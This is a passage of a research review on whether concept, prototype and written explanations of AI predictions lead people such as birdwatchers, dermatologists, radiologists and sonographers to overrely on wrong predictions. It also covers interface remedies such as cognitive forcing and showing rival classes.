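Spitzer and colleagues suggest that experts notice when the examples show different species and then trust their own judgement. However, the examples showed different species in only 40% of the mismatched cases where the AI was wrong. In the rest, all three showed the same species, sometimes the correct one. In one case, the AI called a Tennessee warbler an orange-crowned warbler, but all three examples were Tennessee warblers. Some experts may therefore have kept their answer because the photographs confirmed it.

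Mismatched photographs also did harm when the AI was right, making non-experts whose first answer was wrong 26 percentage points less likely to switch to the correct advice. The researchers made mismatches equally common for right and wrong predictions, so paying attention to them could not help overall. In a working system, similar photographs of other species may well be more common when the label is wrong, which would make a mismatch a useful warning. Whether they are would have to be measured for each model, and hiding the species names makes such a warning harder to notice.

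Spitzer and colleagues found that one set of photographs misled experts more than another. They had no condition in which experts saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, so they could not measure what either set added to the prediction. Experts improved by 9.5 percentage points after seeing the prediction with photographs and by 8.7 after seeing it with written explanations, but the prediction alone might have produced the same gains.

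### How people come to override a prediction

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) found that similar examples helped people resist an AI's errors, in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They asked 26 people to think aloud while judging cases with the AI's help. One task was about salaries and used tables of personal data, and the other used text. Participants saw either scores for the features that had influenced the prediction or two similar training cases.

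Feature scores did not make people more accurate than they were unaided, and they increased overreliance. With similar cases, people relied less on wrong predictions, and the person and the AI together did better than either alone. From what participants said, Chen, Liao and colleagues identified three routes to overriding the AI. They can be illustrated with the walker's sparrow:

- The person has a strong view of the answer. A birdwatcher who recognises a Savannah sparrow at once will reject "Le Conte's" whatever the explanation shows.
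- The person has a view about the features and finds fault with the explanation. Someone who knows that stripes matter may notice that the model has relied on the throat.
- The person suspects that the AI is unreliable in this case. A blurred photograph or a very different example may be enough to raise the suspicion.

Chen, Liao and colleagues think that examples interfered less than feature scores with the first route. Feature scores show people which features influenced the prediction, which can disrupt an opinion they are still forming. With examples, people compare the cases and learn for themselves which features matter. Examples also helped with the third route, because people took them as a sign that a prediction might be unreliable.

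The format of the examples may explain why these participants did better than Casolin's. Chen, Liao and colleagues showed users the AI's prediction and the true answer for each similar case. If the AI had misjudged one of the two cases, the user had a direct reason to doubt it on the new one. Casolin and colleagues left the labels out to keep the amount of information comparable with the highlights. Their participants could see that two birds looked like the one they were judging, but not the birds' species or whether the model had classified them correctly.

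Still, the experiment had only 26 participants, and 42% of them called themselves experts in machine learning. It also cannot separate the effect of the examples from that of the prediction, because participants worked unaided in the baseline condition. Chen, Liao and colleagues acknowledge that thinking aloud may have made participants more attentive than usual, but thinking aloud does not guarantee a good result. The eleven people who thought aloud in Buçinca's meal study followed more wrong recommendations when shown similar plates than when shown ingredients.

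Whether examples mislead a person also depends on how well that person does the task unaided. In the experiment by Casolin and colleagues, examples and highlights differed in effect only among participants whose first answers were at least as accurate as the AI's, and even there the evidence was weak. Measurement may partly explain this, because people can give up a right answer only if they had one. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, non-experts who saw photographs of birds initially got only 25 of 300 answers right (about 8%). Consistent examples apparently did not mislead them, but that result is based on very few decisions.

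The yes-or-no task of Nguyen and colleagues avoids this limitation because it counts accepting a wrong label as overreliance, even when the person knows nothing about flycatchers. The results also show how much ability helps, since users without explanations accepted 59% of the wrong bird labels but only about 29% of the wrong labels for familiar objects.

### The same question for written explanations

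If any plausible explanation makes people accept more predictions, the problem is not specific to concepts and prototypes. Language models offer a comparison because their explanations are text and usually come with the answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), whose first author also led HIVE, uses "explanation" for the supporting details in such an answer, whether or not they reflect how the model reached it.

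The main experiment was preregistered and had 308 participants. They answered difficult questions with objectively correct answers, using prepared responses attributed to a fictitious model called Theta. The responses varied in whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources. Every participant saw responses of each kind, so the effect of the explanation does not depend on differences between groups of people.

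Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, and feel more confident in their own answers. Sources also raised confidence, but they increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. Explanations that contradicted themselves led to less overreliance than consistent explanations or no explanation. The visible flaw made people doubt the answer, as it did for the bird experts, who resisted errors better when the photographs did not match the prediction.

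Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of the explanation by showing them one after the other. In their first study, 27 students solved visual puzzles by finding the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heat map. They could revise their answer and confidence each time.

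| | Accuracy | Confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer raised students' accuracy but not their confidence, and seeing the explanation then raised their confidence but not their accuracy. Both increases were statistically significant. On puzzles where the student and the AI had initially disagreed, accuracy after the explanation stayed at 33.7% when the AI was wrong and went from 64.8% to 62.0% when it was right. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that the explanation helped more in one case than in the other, though the sample was small. No group saw the puzzles a third time without an explanation, so some of the added confidence may have come from spending more time on them.

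Two further studies by Cohen and colleagues used separate groups of 20 people and an AI that was right on six of ten questions. On the visual puzzles, neither written explanations nor heat maps significantly improved accuracy over the AI's answer alone. On questions from the LSAT, however, explanations written by a language model helped with both right and wrong answers:

| LSAT questions | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
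|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With the language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

This is good evidence that explanations don't always make people more accepting. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written arguments suit verbal questions better than visual puzzles. The result also fits Fok and Weld's theory, since a reader can check an argument against the text of the question. But the sample was small, and Cohen and colleagues report identical test statistics for the overall differences in accuracy and in corrected errors, so at least one is probably a copying mistake. Participants still left more than half of the AI's wrong answers uncorrected.

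In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed the AI more often when its prediction came with a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone (p = 0.03), but accuracy did not change significantly. More persuasive wording did not increase reliance further. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants rated explanations of the AI's verdict as more useful than no explanation, but overreliance (p = 0.31) and overall reliance did not differ significantly between the groups.

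Explanations other than similar photographs can therefore also lead people to accept more errors, but explaining a prediction does not always have this effect. None of these experiments tested lists of concepts, which Bogani and colleagues later compared with unexplained labels.

### Newer prototype networks

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare a newer prototype network's explanations with its labels alone and report how often people follow right and wrong predictions. The closest is *EPIC* (2025), which introduces a way to add prototypes to an already trained classifier. Its user study asked people to judge right and wrong predictions, as HIVE did, and compared the results with random guessing. On both birds and ImageNet, people agreed with right predictions significantly more often than chance. Someone who accepted every label would also pass that test, so the result does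 not show that the prototypes helped people notice errors.

*ProDG* (2026) generates images to serve as prototypes. Participants in its user study rated how similar the prototypes looked to the input and chose which of two explanations suited a picture better. Neither task required them to accept or reject a prediction.

*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested prototype explanations of a model that drives a simulated racing car. Half of the 50 users saw prototype images for the car's actions, and the other half were told only that no explanation was available. The prototypes helped users anticipate the car's failures without making them more confident overall. This is encouraging, but the users only predicted what the car would do and did not have to decide whether to follow its advice.

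## 2024 to 2025: confidence and accuracy of clinicians shown concepts and prototypes

Unlike most people in the bird experiments, clinicians can judge their images without help, and they already look for many of the features that a concept explanation lists. They should therefore find it easier to notice a false feature or a poor match. Four experiments from 2024 and 2025 tested concept or prototype explanations with radiologists, dermatologists and sonographers. Three measured self-reported confidence, which rose in at least some cases when explanations were added. Only the fourth, which did not measure confidence, found a clear gain in overall accuracy.

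### Six radiologists and 36 lung nodules

In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) tested Proto-Caps, a model that rates lung nodules on CT scans from 1 (benign) to 5 (malignant). It scores each nodule on features that radiologists also use, such as roundness and margin sharpness. For each feature, it finds the most similar stored example, and it computes the malignancy rating from these examples. A radiologist might see a margin score of 4 beside a picture of a training nodule with a similar margin.

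In an earlier paper on the model, *Interpretable Medical Image Classification using Prototype Learning and Privileged Information* (2023), Gallée, Beer and Götz expected the examples to help expose errors. They described a nodule whose margin looked quite different from its prototype's, and argued that such differences would raise suspicion about the malignancy rating.

Six radiologists at University Hospital Ulm rated 36 nodules. Twelve came with the model's malignancy rating alone, twelve with the rating and feature scores, and twelve with the rating, feature scores and prototypes. The model, Proto-Caps, has a reported accuracy of 93%, but Gallée and colleagues chose the nodules so that half of its predictions in each group of twelve were wrong.

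| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' accuracy | best with scores and prototypes | worst with scores and prototypes, about the same with scores alone as with no explanation |
| Confidence in the model's output | about the same on all three displays | tended to rise with the amount of explanation |

The prototypes seem to have reassured the radiologists about wrong ratings. Gallée and colleagues link this to the psychological finding, reviewed by Koehler, that explaining a hypothesis makes people more confident in it.

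This evidence is weak, however. Each display used a different set of twelve nodules, and the predictions were wrong for only six in each set, so one or two misleading nodules in the prototype group could have produced the whole pattern. With six nodules, each one changes a radiologist's accuracy by about 17 percentage points. Gallée and colleagues present the results as box plots without statistical tests, and they did not test a display that showed prototypes without scores. The radiologists also saw only a single slice, without the patient's history or the three-dimensional view they normally use. Gallée and colleagues suspect that this made them less confident and easier to persuade.

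The experiment is a good reason to run a larger one, but it cannot establish whether prototypes increase overreliance, or by how much. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, and rated every study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias. They also describe the Ulm result as a rise in confidence for both right and wrong predictions, whereas Gallée and colleagues report a rise only for wrong ones.

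A model that is right 93% of the time would make two or three mistakes on 36 nodules, not 18. With so few errors, the radiologists' overall accuracy could rise even if they corrected fewer of them. Some of those errors would be missed cancers.

Five of the six radiologists said the feature scores had helped them judge malignancy, and three said the same of the prototypes. One said these examples could help radiologists notice parts of the nodule they had overlooked at first. Others worried that inexperienced colleagues might rely too much on a model that uses only the image.

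### Melanoma explanations in dermatologists' own terms

A much larger experiment used concept explanations. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a model that distinguishes melanomas from nevi, or ordinary moles. Fourteen dermatologists had marked the features that supported the known diagnosis in 3,611 images, choosing from a list of established criteria such as "grey patterns" and "black dots or globules in the periphery". The model learned to detect these features and diagnoses melanoma when it finds at least two that indicate it. Its explanation names the detected features, outlines the regions where it found them, and describes the evidence for them as strong or weak. Clinicians could read the features but not correct them, whereas participants in Furby and colleagues' dermatology experiment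 with a CBM could do both.

The 116 clinicians who finished the study diagnosed the same 15 images in each of three phases, which were at least two weeks apart. Nobody told them the images were the same. One of the 15 was a repeat, and seven of the other 14 were melanomas. The clinicians worked unaided in the first phase, with only the model's diagnosis in the second, and with the diagnosis and its explanation in the third.

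They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on melanomas and the accuracy on nevi. It was 66.2% unaided and rose to 72.3% with the model's diagnosis. Explanations changed the results as follows:

| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the model, all predictions | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with the model, wrong predictions | 63.0% | 67.9% |
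| Confidence in own diagnosis, from 1 to 10 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Trust in the model's diagnosis, from 1 to 10 | 6.7 | 7.0 |

The gain in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.34). Clinicians agreed with the model significantly more often overall. Their agreement with its wrong predictions increased more, but this estimate was less certain (95% confidence interval −1.2 to +10.9 points).

Chanda and colleagues report that explanations raised confidence by 12.25% and trust by 17.52%, both clearly beyond chance. These figures look much bigger than the changes in the table, probably because they average the relative changes for individual images, which exaggerates increases. For example, if a clinician's confidence goes from 5 to 10 on one image and from 10 to 5 on another, the relative changes are +100% and −50%, which average to +25% even though the mean rating is unchanged. The mean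 ratings in the table rose by only about 3.5%. They are calculated from the averages that Chanda and colleagues give for certain and uncertain predictions.

The agreement figures also allow a rough estimate of discrimination. The model had a balanced accuracy of 81% on the test images. If it was right on 81% of the images that clinicians saw, they must have accepted about 80% of its right predictions without explanations and 82% with them. That gives a d′ of about 0.5 in both phases, while c moves from about −0.6 to −0.7. With explanations, clinicians were slightly more willing to accept the model's diagnoses but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly concludes that nearly all types of clinical explanation change the weight clinicians give to AI advice without necessarily helping them distinguish good advice from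 bad.

Chanda and colleagues' main results separate clinicians' confidence by how certain the model was, but not by whether it was correct. Confidence rose by 0.28 points where the model was certain and by 0.22 points where it was not. Uncertain predictions should contain more errors, so the similar rise suggests that confidence also grew when the model was wrong. With explanations, trust averaged 6.95 for certain predictions and 6.96 for uncertain ones, even though the display showed clinicians when the evidence was weak. This evidence is indirect, but the data that Chanda and colleagues published with the paper should allow a direct test.

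Clinicians' trust depended partly on whether the explanation matched their own reasoning. In the unaided phase, they had marked the features that supported their diagnosis. When both they and the model diagnosed melanoma, they trusted the model somewhat more if it named the same features (correlation 0.23). For nevi the correlation was slightly negative, perhaps because the model often gave "melanoma simulator" as its reason and many clinicians disagreed with that description. Agreement on the reasons is some evidence that a diagnosis is correct, but a clinician and a model can also agree because both rely on the same misleading feature.

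### An eye-tracking study with a gain in accuracy

A year later, the same research group reported in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) that explanations did improve accuracy. They had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images with an improved version of the model. The dermatologists first saw only the model's diagnosis, then saw it with an explanation at least two weeks later. A webcam or a dedicated device tracked their eyes.

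| | 2024 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 116 | 76 |
| Unaided phase | yes | no |
| Model's balanced accuracy on test images | 81% | 86.5% |
| Features shown | all those detected with high certainty | the most certain one |
| Ratings requested | confidence and trust | none |
| Accuracy with diagnosis only | 72.3% | 79.9% |
| Accuracy with explanation | 73.2% | 82.7% |
| Difference | 0.9 points (p = 0.34) | 2.8 points (p = 0.013) |

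The 2025 paper offers several reasons for the different results. Participants in 2025 had only one task, since they weren't asked to rate their confidence or trust, and the model was more accurate. They also saw a single explanation that was more likely to be right, whereas the many explanations in 2024, some of them uncertain, may have been confusing. This last difference is probably smaller than the paper suggests because, according to the 2024 methods, clinicians saw a weakly supported feature only when the model had found no strongly supported one.

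The two results may not conflict. Estimating from the p-values, the 2024 result is compatible with effects from a loss of about one point to a gain of nearly three, and the 2025 result with gains from about half a point to five. Two studies of the same true effect could easily differ by this much. In the 2025 study, the gain was 3.2 points among the 51 dermatologists with webcams (p = 0.018) and 2.3 points among the 25 with the dedicated device, where it could have been due to chance (p = 0.31). Across both groups, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

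Some of the gain in accuracy may have come from dermatologists following the model more often. In the 753 cases included in the eye-movement analysis, they agreed with the model 85.5% of the time without explanations and 87.4% with them. If they had accepted more predictions regardless of whether they were right, this extra agreement would have raised accuracy by about 1.4 points, half of the observed gain. To achieve the rest, they would have had to get better at choosing which predictions to accept. Chanda and colleagues do not report how often the dermatologists followed wrong predictions, so although explanations may improve accuracy, the study does not show whether they reduce overreliance.

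Both studies always showed the explanations last, on images that participants had already seen. The 2025 paper cites research showing that radiologists remember individual images poorly, but people can get better at a task, or more confident, with practice even if they don't remember any particular image. Including a control group that saw the diagnosis twice without an explanation would have allowed the studies to measure that effect.

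The eye movements show that dermatologists worked harder on cases where they disagreed with the model. With explanations, their eyes came to rest on the screen an average of 22.7 times per case when they disagreed and 16.7 times when they agreed. Without explanations, the averages were 19.6 and 14.2. They may have looked longer because they disagreed, or found a reason to disagree by looking longer. There was also more to look at when the screen included an explanation.

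The evidence on experience is inconsistent. In the 2024 study, clinicians who were more involved in dermoscopy, the examination of moles with a special magnifier, gained slightly more from explanations (a correlation of 0.2). Those who rarely practised it did best with the diagnosis alone and lost the most accuracy when explanations were added. In the 2025 study, the correlation was −0.08, but experience was measured in years as a dermatologist, and a doctor can practise for years without using dermoscopy much. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* describes a skin diagnosis experiment by Xu and colleagues in which explanations made lay people more inclined to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better.

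### Estimating the age of a fetus

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) report the most direct clinical test of ProtoPNet's type of explanation in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*. They asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate gestational age from ultrasound images of the fetal head. Sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, but in this study they had to judge by eye, which none of them had been trained to do.

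Nicolson and colleagues adapted ProtoPNet to output an age range of about two weeks, such as 18 to 20 weeks. They let a prototype count towards several ranges, since neighbouring ages look alike. They also removed weak connections so that four prototypes accounted for 80% of the model's reasoning on average, rather than 42%. The explanation showed heat maps and boxes on the new image beside the matching training images.

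Each participant assessed 65 images in three stages at least a day apart: unaided, with the model's estimate, and with the estimate and its explanation.

| | Unaided | With the model's estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
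| Appropriate reliance | not applicable | 65.8% | 69.2% |

The model's estimate reduced the error by about a third. Adding the explanation reduced it by a further 1.4 days, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6). Nicolson and colleagues compared the two stages as if different people had taken part in each, which makes a real effect harder to detect, but a paired test on the ten individual changes they publish still gives a p-value of about 0.35. Confidence rose by a small but statistically significant amount when explanations were added (p = 0.014). Trust ratings did not change significantly, and if anything they fell.

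Individual results varied widely around the average. With explanations, six participants became more accurate, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. The participant whose agreement fell had lost interest in the algorithm and stopped revealing its predictions. Another complained that the heat maps and boxes often "bore no relationship to the test image".

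Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to become more accurate (perceived helpfulness and change in error had a correlation of −0.74), whereas in the meal study and HIVE, people's ratings were a poor guide to how well they did. The correlation is uncertain because there were only ten participants, and the person whose error grew the most had called the explanations interesting. Participants' age, clinical experience and previous opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit.

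Reliance has a different definition here because estimates of age are rarely exactly right. Nicolson and colleagues call a person overreliant if they move towards the model's estimate when their own unaided estimate was closer to the truth. Suppose a fetus is 30 weeks old, a sonographer estimates 29 and the model outputs 33. If she changes her answer to 30, she counts as overreliant even though she is now exactly right. Nicolson and colleagues acknowledge that they measure whether following the model was justified, not whether the answer improved.

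By this measure, underreliance was about twice as common as overreliance once participants had explanations. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so anyone who copied its estimates would have had an average error nearly five days lower than the group's. Explanations that increased blind acceptance would therefore have looked successful in this experiment if judged by accuracy.

Explanations that point to features of the image at hand may suit clinicians better than prototypes. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a radiography experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which such explanations led to higher accuracy than prototype explanations. The same explanations also made radiologists more receptive to the AI's advice, largely without the radiologists noticing.

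### When added confidence is harmless, useful or harmful

In Ud Din and colleagues' review, 24 of the 33 studies that explicitly measured trust or confidence reported a positive effect of explanations. Only six of the review's 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations affected safety, for instance by checking how often clinicians accepted wrong predictions. Two of the six found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect, and the review classed the Ulm study as mixed.

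Whether a rise in confidence matters depends on what the clinician does differently as a result and on whether the diagnosis is right. For example, a dermatologist might ask a colleague for a second opinion whenever her confidence in a diagnosis is below 7 out of 10.

| Change in confidence | Her diagnosis is right | Her diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| From 6 to 8 | useful: she skips an unnecessary second opinion | harmful: she skips a second opinion that might have caught the error |
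| From 8 to 9 | harmless: she would not have asked anyway | harmless here: she would not have asked anyway |
| From 8 to 6 | costly: she asks for an unnecessary second opinion | useful: a colleague may catch the error |

Suppose a clinician makes 100 diagnoses and gets 73 right, about the accuracy of the clinicians in the 2024 melanoma study. If explanations raise her confidence from 6 to 8 on ten of them, regardless of whether they are correct, and she no longer seeks second opinions on those ten, she avoids about seven unnecessary second opinions and leaves about three errors unreviewed. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the harm of a missed melanoma compares with the value of a colleague's time.

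The table sorts cases by the clinician's final diagnosis. Sorting by the model's prediction can mislead, because a doctor who overrules a wrong prediction may rightly become more confident in her own answer. Gallée and colleagues sorted by the model's prediction, but they asked about confidence in the model's output, so a rise in confidence for wrong predictions is still a bad sign.

Nicolson and colleagues saw a possible sign of better calibration among the participants who found the prototypes helpful. These participants gave more ratings of 2 and 4 and fewer of 3, so the explanations may have helped them tell good estimates from bad ones. The others mostly stayed at 3. Ratings can spread out without becoming more accurate, so checking for better calibration would require comparing the ratings with the error on each image.

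Explanations of why a model is uncertain have had more selective effects. In a small study with medical experts, *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) found that such explanations raised the experts' confidence in correct predictions and lowered it in wrong ones that the model had marked as uncertain. The reported improvement did not extend to errors the model made with low uncertainty, where a warning would have been most useful. Even when shown uncertainty scores, the experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses.

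Confidence may also affect how people respond to later advice. In the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, each additional point of confidence in a first answer, on a five-point scale, was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to an AI answer that contradicted it. That confidence came before any explanation, so the experiment did not directly test the confidence that explanations add. If both kinds of confidence have the same effect, an explanation that persuades a clinician of a wrong diagnosis will also make the clinician harder to correct.

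## Interfaces designed to make users check the explanation

In most of the experiments so far, people could ignore the explanation. Since 2021, researchers have also tested interfaces that make people think before they accept a prediction, or that make mistakes easier to find. The table lists these interfaces in roughly the order researchers tried them.

| Remedy | What the user does differently | Cause of overreliance it addresses | User test with concepts or prototypes? |
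|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing (2021) | answers first, waits for the advice or has to ask for it | people accept advice without thinking about it | partly: lists of ingredients from a simulated AI |
| Cheaper checking (2022) | follows a path drawn through a maze | checking takes too much effort | no |
| Examples from rival classes (2023) | compares the photograph with several species | the explanation shows only the winning class | yes: whole photographs |
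| Evidence for a chosen diagnosis (2023–2024) | names a diagnosis and asks for the evidence | a recommendation steers the user from the start | none reported for the concept-based tool |
| User-chosen regions (2024) | picks the regions that the model compares | the model may compare irrelevant regions | yes: photographs with matched patches |

### Making people think first

After their first meal study, Buçinca and colleagues suspected that people accept recommendations without thinking about the explanation. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried to prevent this with cognitive forcing, a term from medicine for measures such as checklists that interrupt a quick judgement. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour, choosing each from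 a list of about ten. A simulated AI made suggestions, 75% of which were correct.

In two simple designs, the suggestion and its explanation appeared at once. Three forcing designs added an obstacle:

- Participants gave their own answer first and could change it after seeing the AI's.
- They waited 30 seconds while a message told them that the AI was processing the image.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

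As in the earlier study, the explanation included a concept-like list of the ingredients the AI had supposedly recognised. The AI's errors resembled the missed stripes on the Savannah sparrow. It failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing the one with the second most, so anyone who compared the list with the photograph could find the mistake. But the explanation also gave estimates of flavour similarity and carbohydrate reduction, which are closer to ordinary feature scores. The experiment also included no errors where the list was complete and accurate.

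| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's choice of ingredient to remove | not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Got the whole replacement right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI's whole replacement | not applicable | 30% | 26% |

Forcing reduced overreliance on the first choice by 16 percentage points (p = 0.003). The four-point reduction for the whole replacement could be due to chance. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. People who had no AI still did much better on these meals than either group.

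Forcing did not improve accuracy across all meals. Participants picked the right ingredient to remove 57% of the time with forcing and 56% with the simple designs. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that accuracy when the suggestion was right fell from about 72% to 67%. This estimate is rough and the drop may be due to chance, but a real drop could mean that people became more reluctant to follow any suggestion.

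No group saw the suggestions without an explanation, so the experiment cannot establish whether forcing made people check the list of ingredients. Overreliance would also fall without any checking if people answered first and kept that answer, or if they never clicked the button to see the explanation.

Experiments with prototypes suggest that attention alone is not enough to prevent overreliance. HIVE's participants had to rate every pair of patches, a strong form of forcing, but still accepted many of ProtoPNet's errors. In Casolin and colleagues' experiment, people gave a first answer, yet similar photographs still increased overreliance. Neither experiment included a version without forcing, so overreliance might have been even higher without it.

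Users rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple designs (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). They also rated them slightly lower on trust and on how much they would like to use the system, but these differences were not significant. Participants who trusted the system more or wanted to use it more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so choosing the interface that people like best might leave more errors uncorrected.

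The benefit also depended on the person. Buçinca and colleagues split participants by "need for cognition", a questionnaire score for how much someone enjoys demanding thought. In the higher-scoring half, forcing reduced overreliance on the first choice from 77% to 57%. In the other half it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not significant. People in that half more often picked some other wrong ingredient, so their lower rates do not mean that they judged the AI better. The higher-scoring half gained more from forcing, but they were also the ones who trusted and liked it significantly less than the simple designs. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision.

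### Making the check cheaper

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people often have a reason for not checking. A person can do the task alone, use the explanation to verify the AI's answer, or follow the AI without checking. In their account, people weigh the effort of each option against what they stand to gain. An explanation will not reduce overreliance if checking it takes about as much work as doing the task.

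For example, suppose that an AI is right 80% of the time and a careful check always leads to the right answer. Checking then raises the chance of being right by 20 percentage points. If a right answer earns 50 cents, checking earns an extra 10 cents on average, and if it earns one cent, checking earns an extra fifth of a cent. Someone who will make the effort only for at least five cents will check in the first case and follow the AI in the second.

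Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. The explanation was a path drawn from the start to that exit. If the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

| Change to the task or explanation | Overreliance |
|---|---|
| Drawn path added to the AI's suggestion, easy maze (10 × 10 squares) | no clear change |
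| Drawn path added, medium maze (25 × 25) | no clear change |
| Drawn path added, hard maze (50 × 50) | fell |
| Written directions ("left, up, right") instead of a drawn path, medium and hard mazes | rose |
| Path turns blue after crossing a wall, hard maze | fell to zero |
| Bonus for a right answer raised from 1 to 50 cents, hard maze | fell |

The first three rows compare against a group that saw only the suggestion, so the explanation caused the fall in the hard maze, where accuracy also rose. Written directions worked no better than no explanation, presumably because tracing them through the maze is tedious. The result for the blue path is less certain, since only 15 people saw it.

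In the last study, participants could give up part of their payment to get an explanation. On average, they gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for a drawn path in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a drawn path than for written directions. They were willing to pay more for explanations that saved them more work. In HIVE, people said they would give up accuracy to keep ProtoTree's explanations, even though these had barely helped them find errors.

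This remedy comes from a maze task that used neither concepts nor prototypes. Mazes suit it unusually well because a path through a wall is plainly invalid, and Vasconcelos and colleagues made sure that every wrong suggestion came with such a path. They caution that highlights in image classification give less complete information about how a model works. Comparing ProtoPNet's patches is laborious and mostly inconclusive, so it may be reasonable for users to skip that check.

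Concept lists are closer to the maze, because a user can see at a glance whether a chest is striped. Checking six boxes also takes much less effort than checking 112 attributes. But a shorter list is more likely to omit a feature that separates two species, so shortening it to make checking easier may make the check less informative. No experiment described here has measured that trade-off.

### Showing the runner-up beside the winner

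Another problem is that good matches with the predicted class do not show whether a different class matches better. Adding rival classes to the explanation addresses this. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), short for "probable-class nearest neighbours", does so for explanations that show similar photographs. Instead of five training photographs of the predicted species, the user sees one from each of the five species that the model ranks as most probable.

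One of their examples is a photograph of a pine warbler that a classifier labels as a yellow-throated vireo, giving vireo a probability of 49% and pine warbler 48%. The usual explanation would show five vireos. Both species have a yellow throat and white wing bars, so the user would find these features in both the photograph and the vireos and have little reason to doubt the label.

The PCNN display would put one vireo next to one pine warbler, followed by a blue-winged warbler, an orchard oriole and a hooded warbler. The yellow throat and wing bars fit both leading candidates, so they are no longer enough to identify the bird. The user has to look for a difference, such as the bill, which is thick and slightly hooked in the vireo and thinner in the warbler. If the bill is visible, the user can reject the label even if they didn't know beforehand that the bill mattered.

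The same display can also make users doubt a correct label. If the photograph had shown a vireo and the model had labeled it correctly, the pine warbler would still have appeared beside it. A user who could not see the bill might then reject the correct label, though they would have accepted it if the display had shown five vireos.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the two displays on 60 lay users, of whom 33 saw only the predicted species and 27 saw the five probable species. Each user accepted or rejected 30 bird labels, about half of which were wrong. The d′ and c values below are estimates from the group averages. The last row applies the same acceptance rates to a model that is right 88.6% of the time, which was their model's accuracy on the full set of test photographs.

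| | Five photographs of the predicted species | One photograph from each of five species |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 91.0% | 79.8% |
| Wrong labels accepted | 77.7% | 50.7% |
| Accuracy in the study | 54.6% | 64.6% |
| d′ (discrimination) | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| c (acceptance bias) | −1.05 | −0.43 |
| Accuracy if 88.6% of labels were right | 83% | 76% |

Overreliance fell by 27 percentage points, the largest reduction in any of these experiments with prototypes in the broad sense. Users seem to have become somewhat better at telling correct labels from wrong ones, but most of the change came from their being less willing to accept labels at all. They rejected more than twice as many correct labels as before.

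With a fairly accurate model, users who saw the rival species would catch about 31 more errors per 1,000 photographs but reject about 99 more correct labels. At these acceptance rates, showing the rival species improves accuracy only if the model is right less than about 71% of the time. It could still be worthwhile with a better model if missing an error is much worse than taking a needless second look. People might also reject fewer labels if they learned that the model was usually right.

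Users who saw rival species also saw only one photograph of the predicted species instead of five, which may have made correct labels harder to recognise. Showing five photographs of the predicted species and five of the second-ranked species would help separate this effect from the effect of showing rivals. The experiment also had no group that saw only the label, so it does not show whether either display was better than no photographs.

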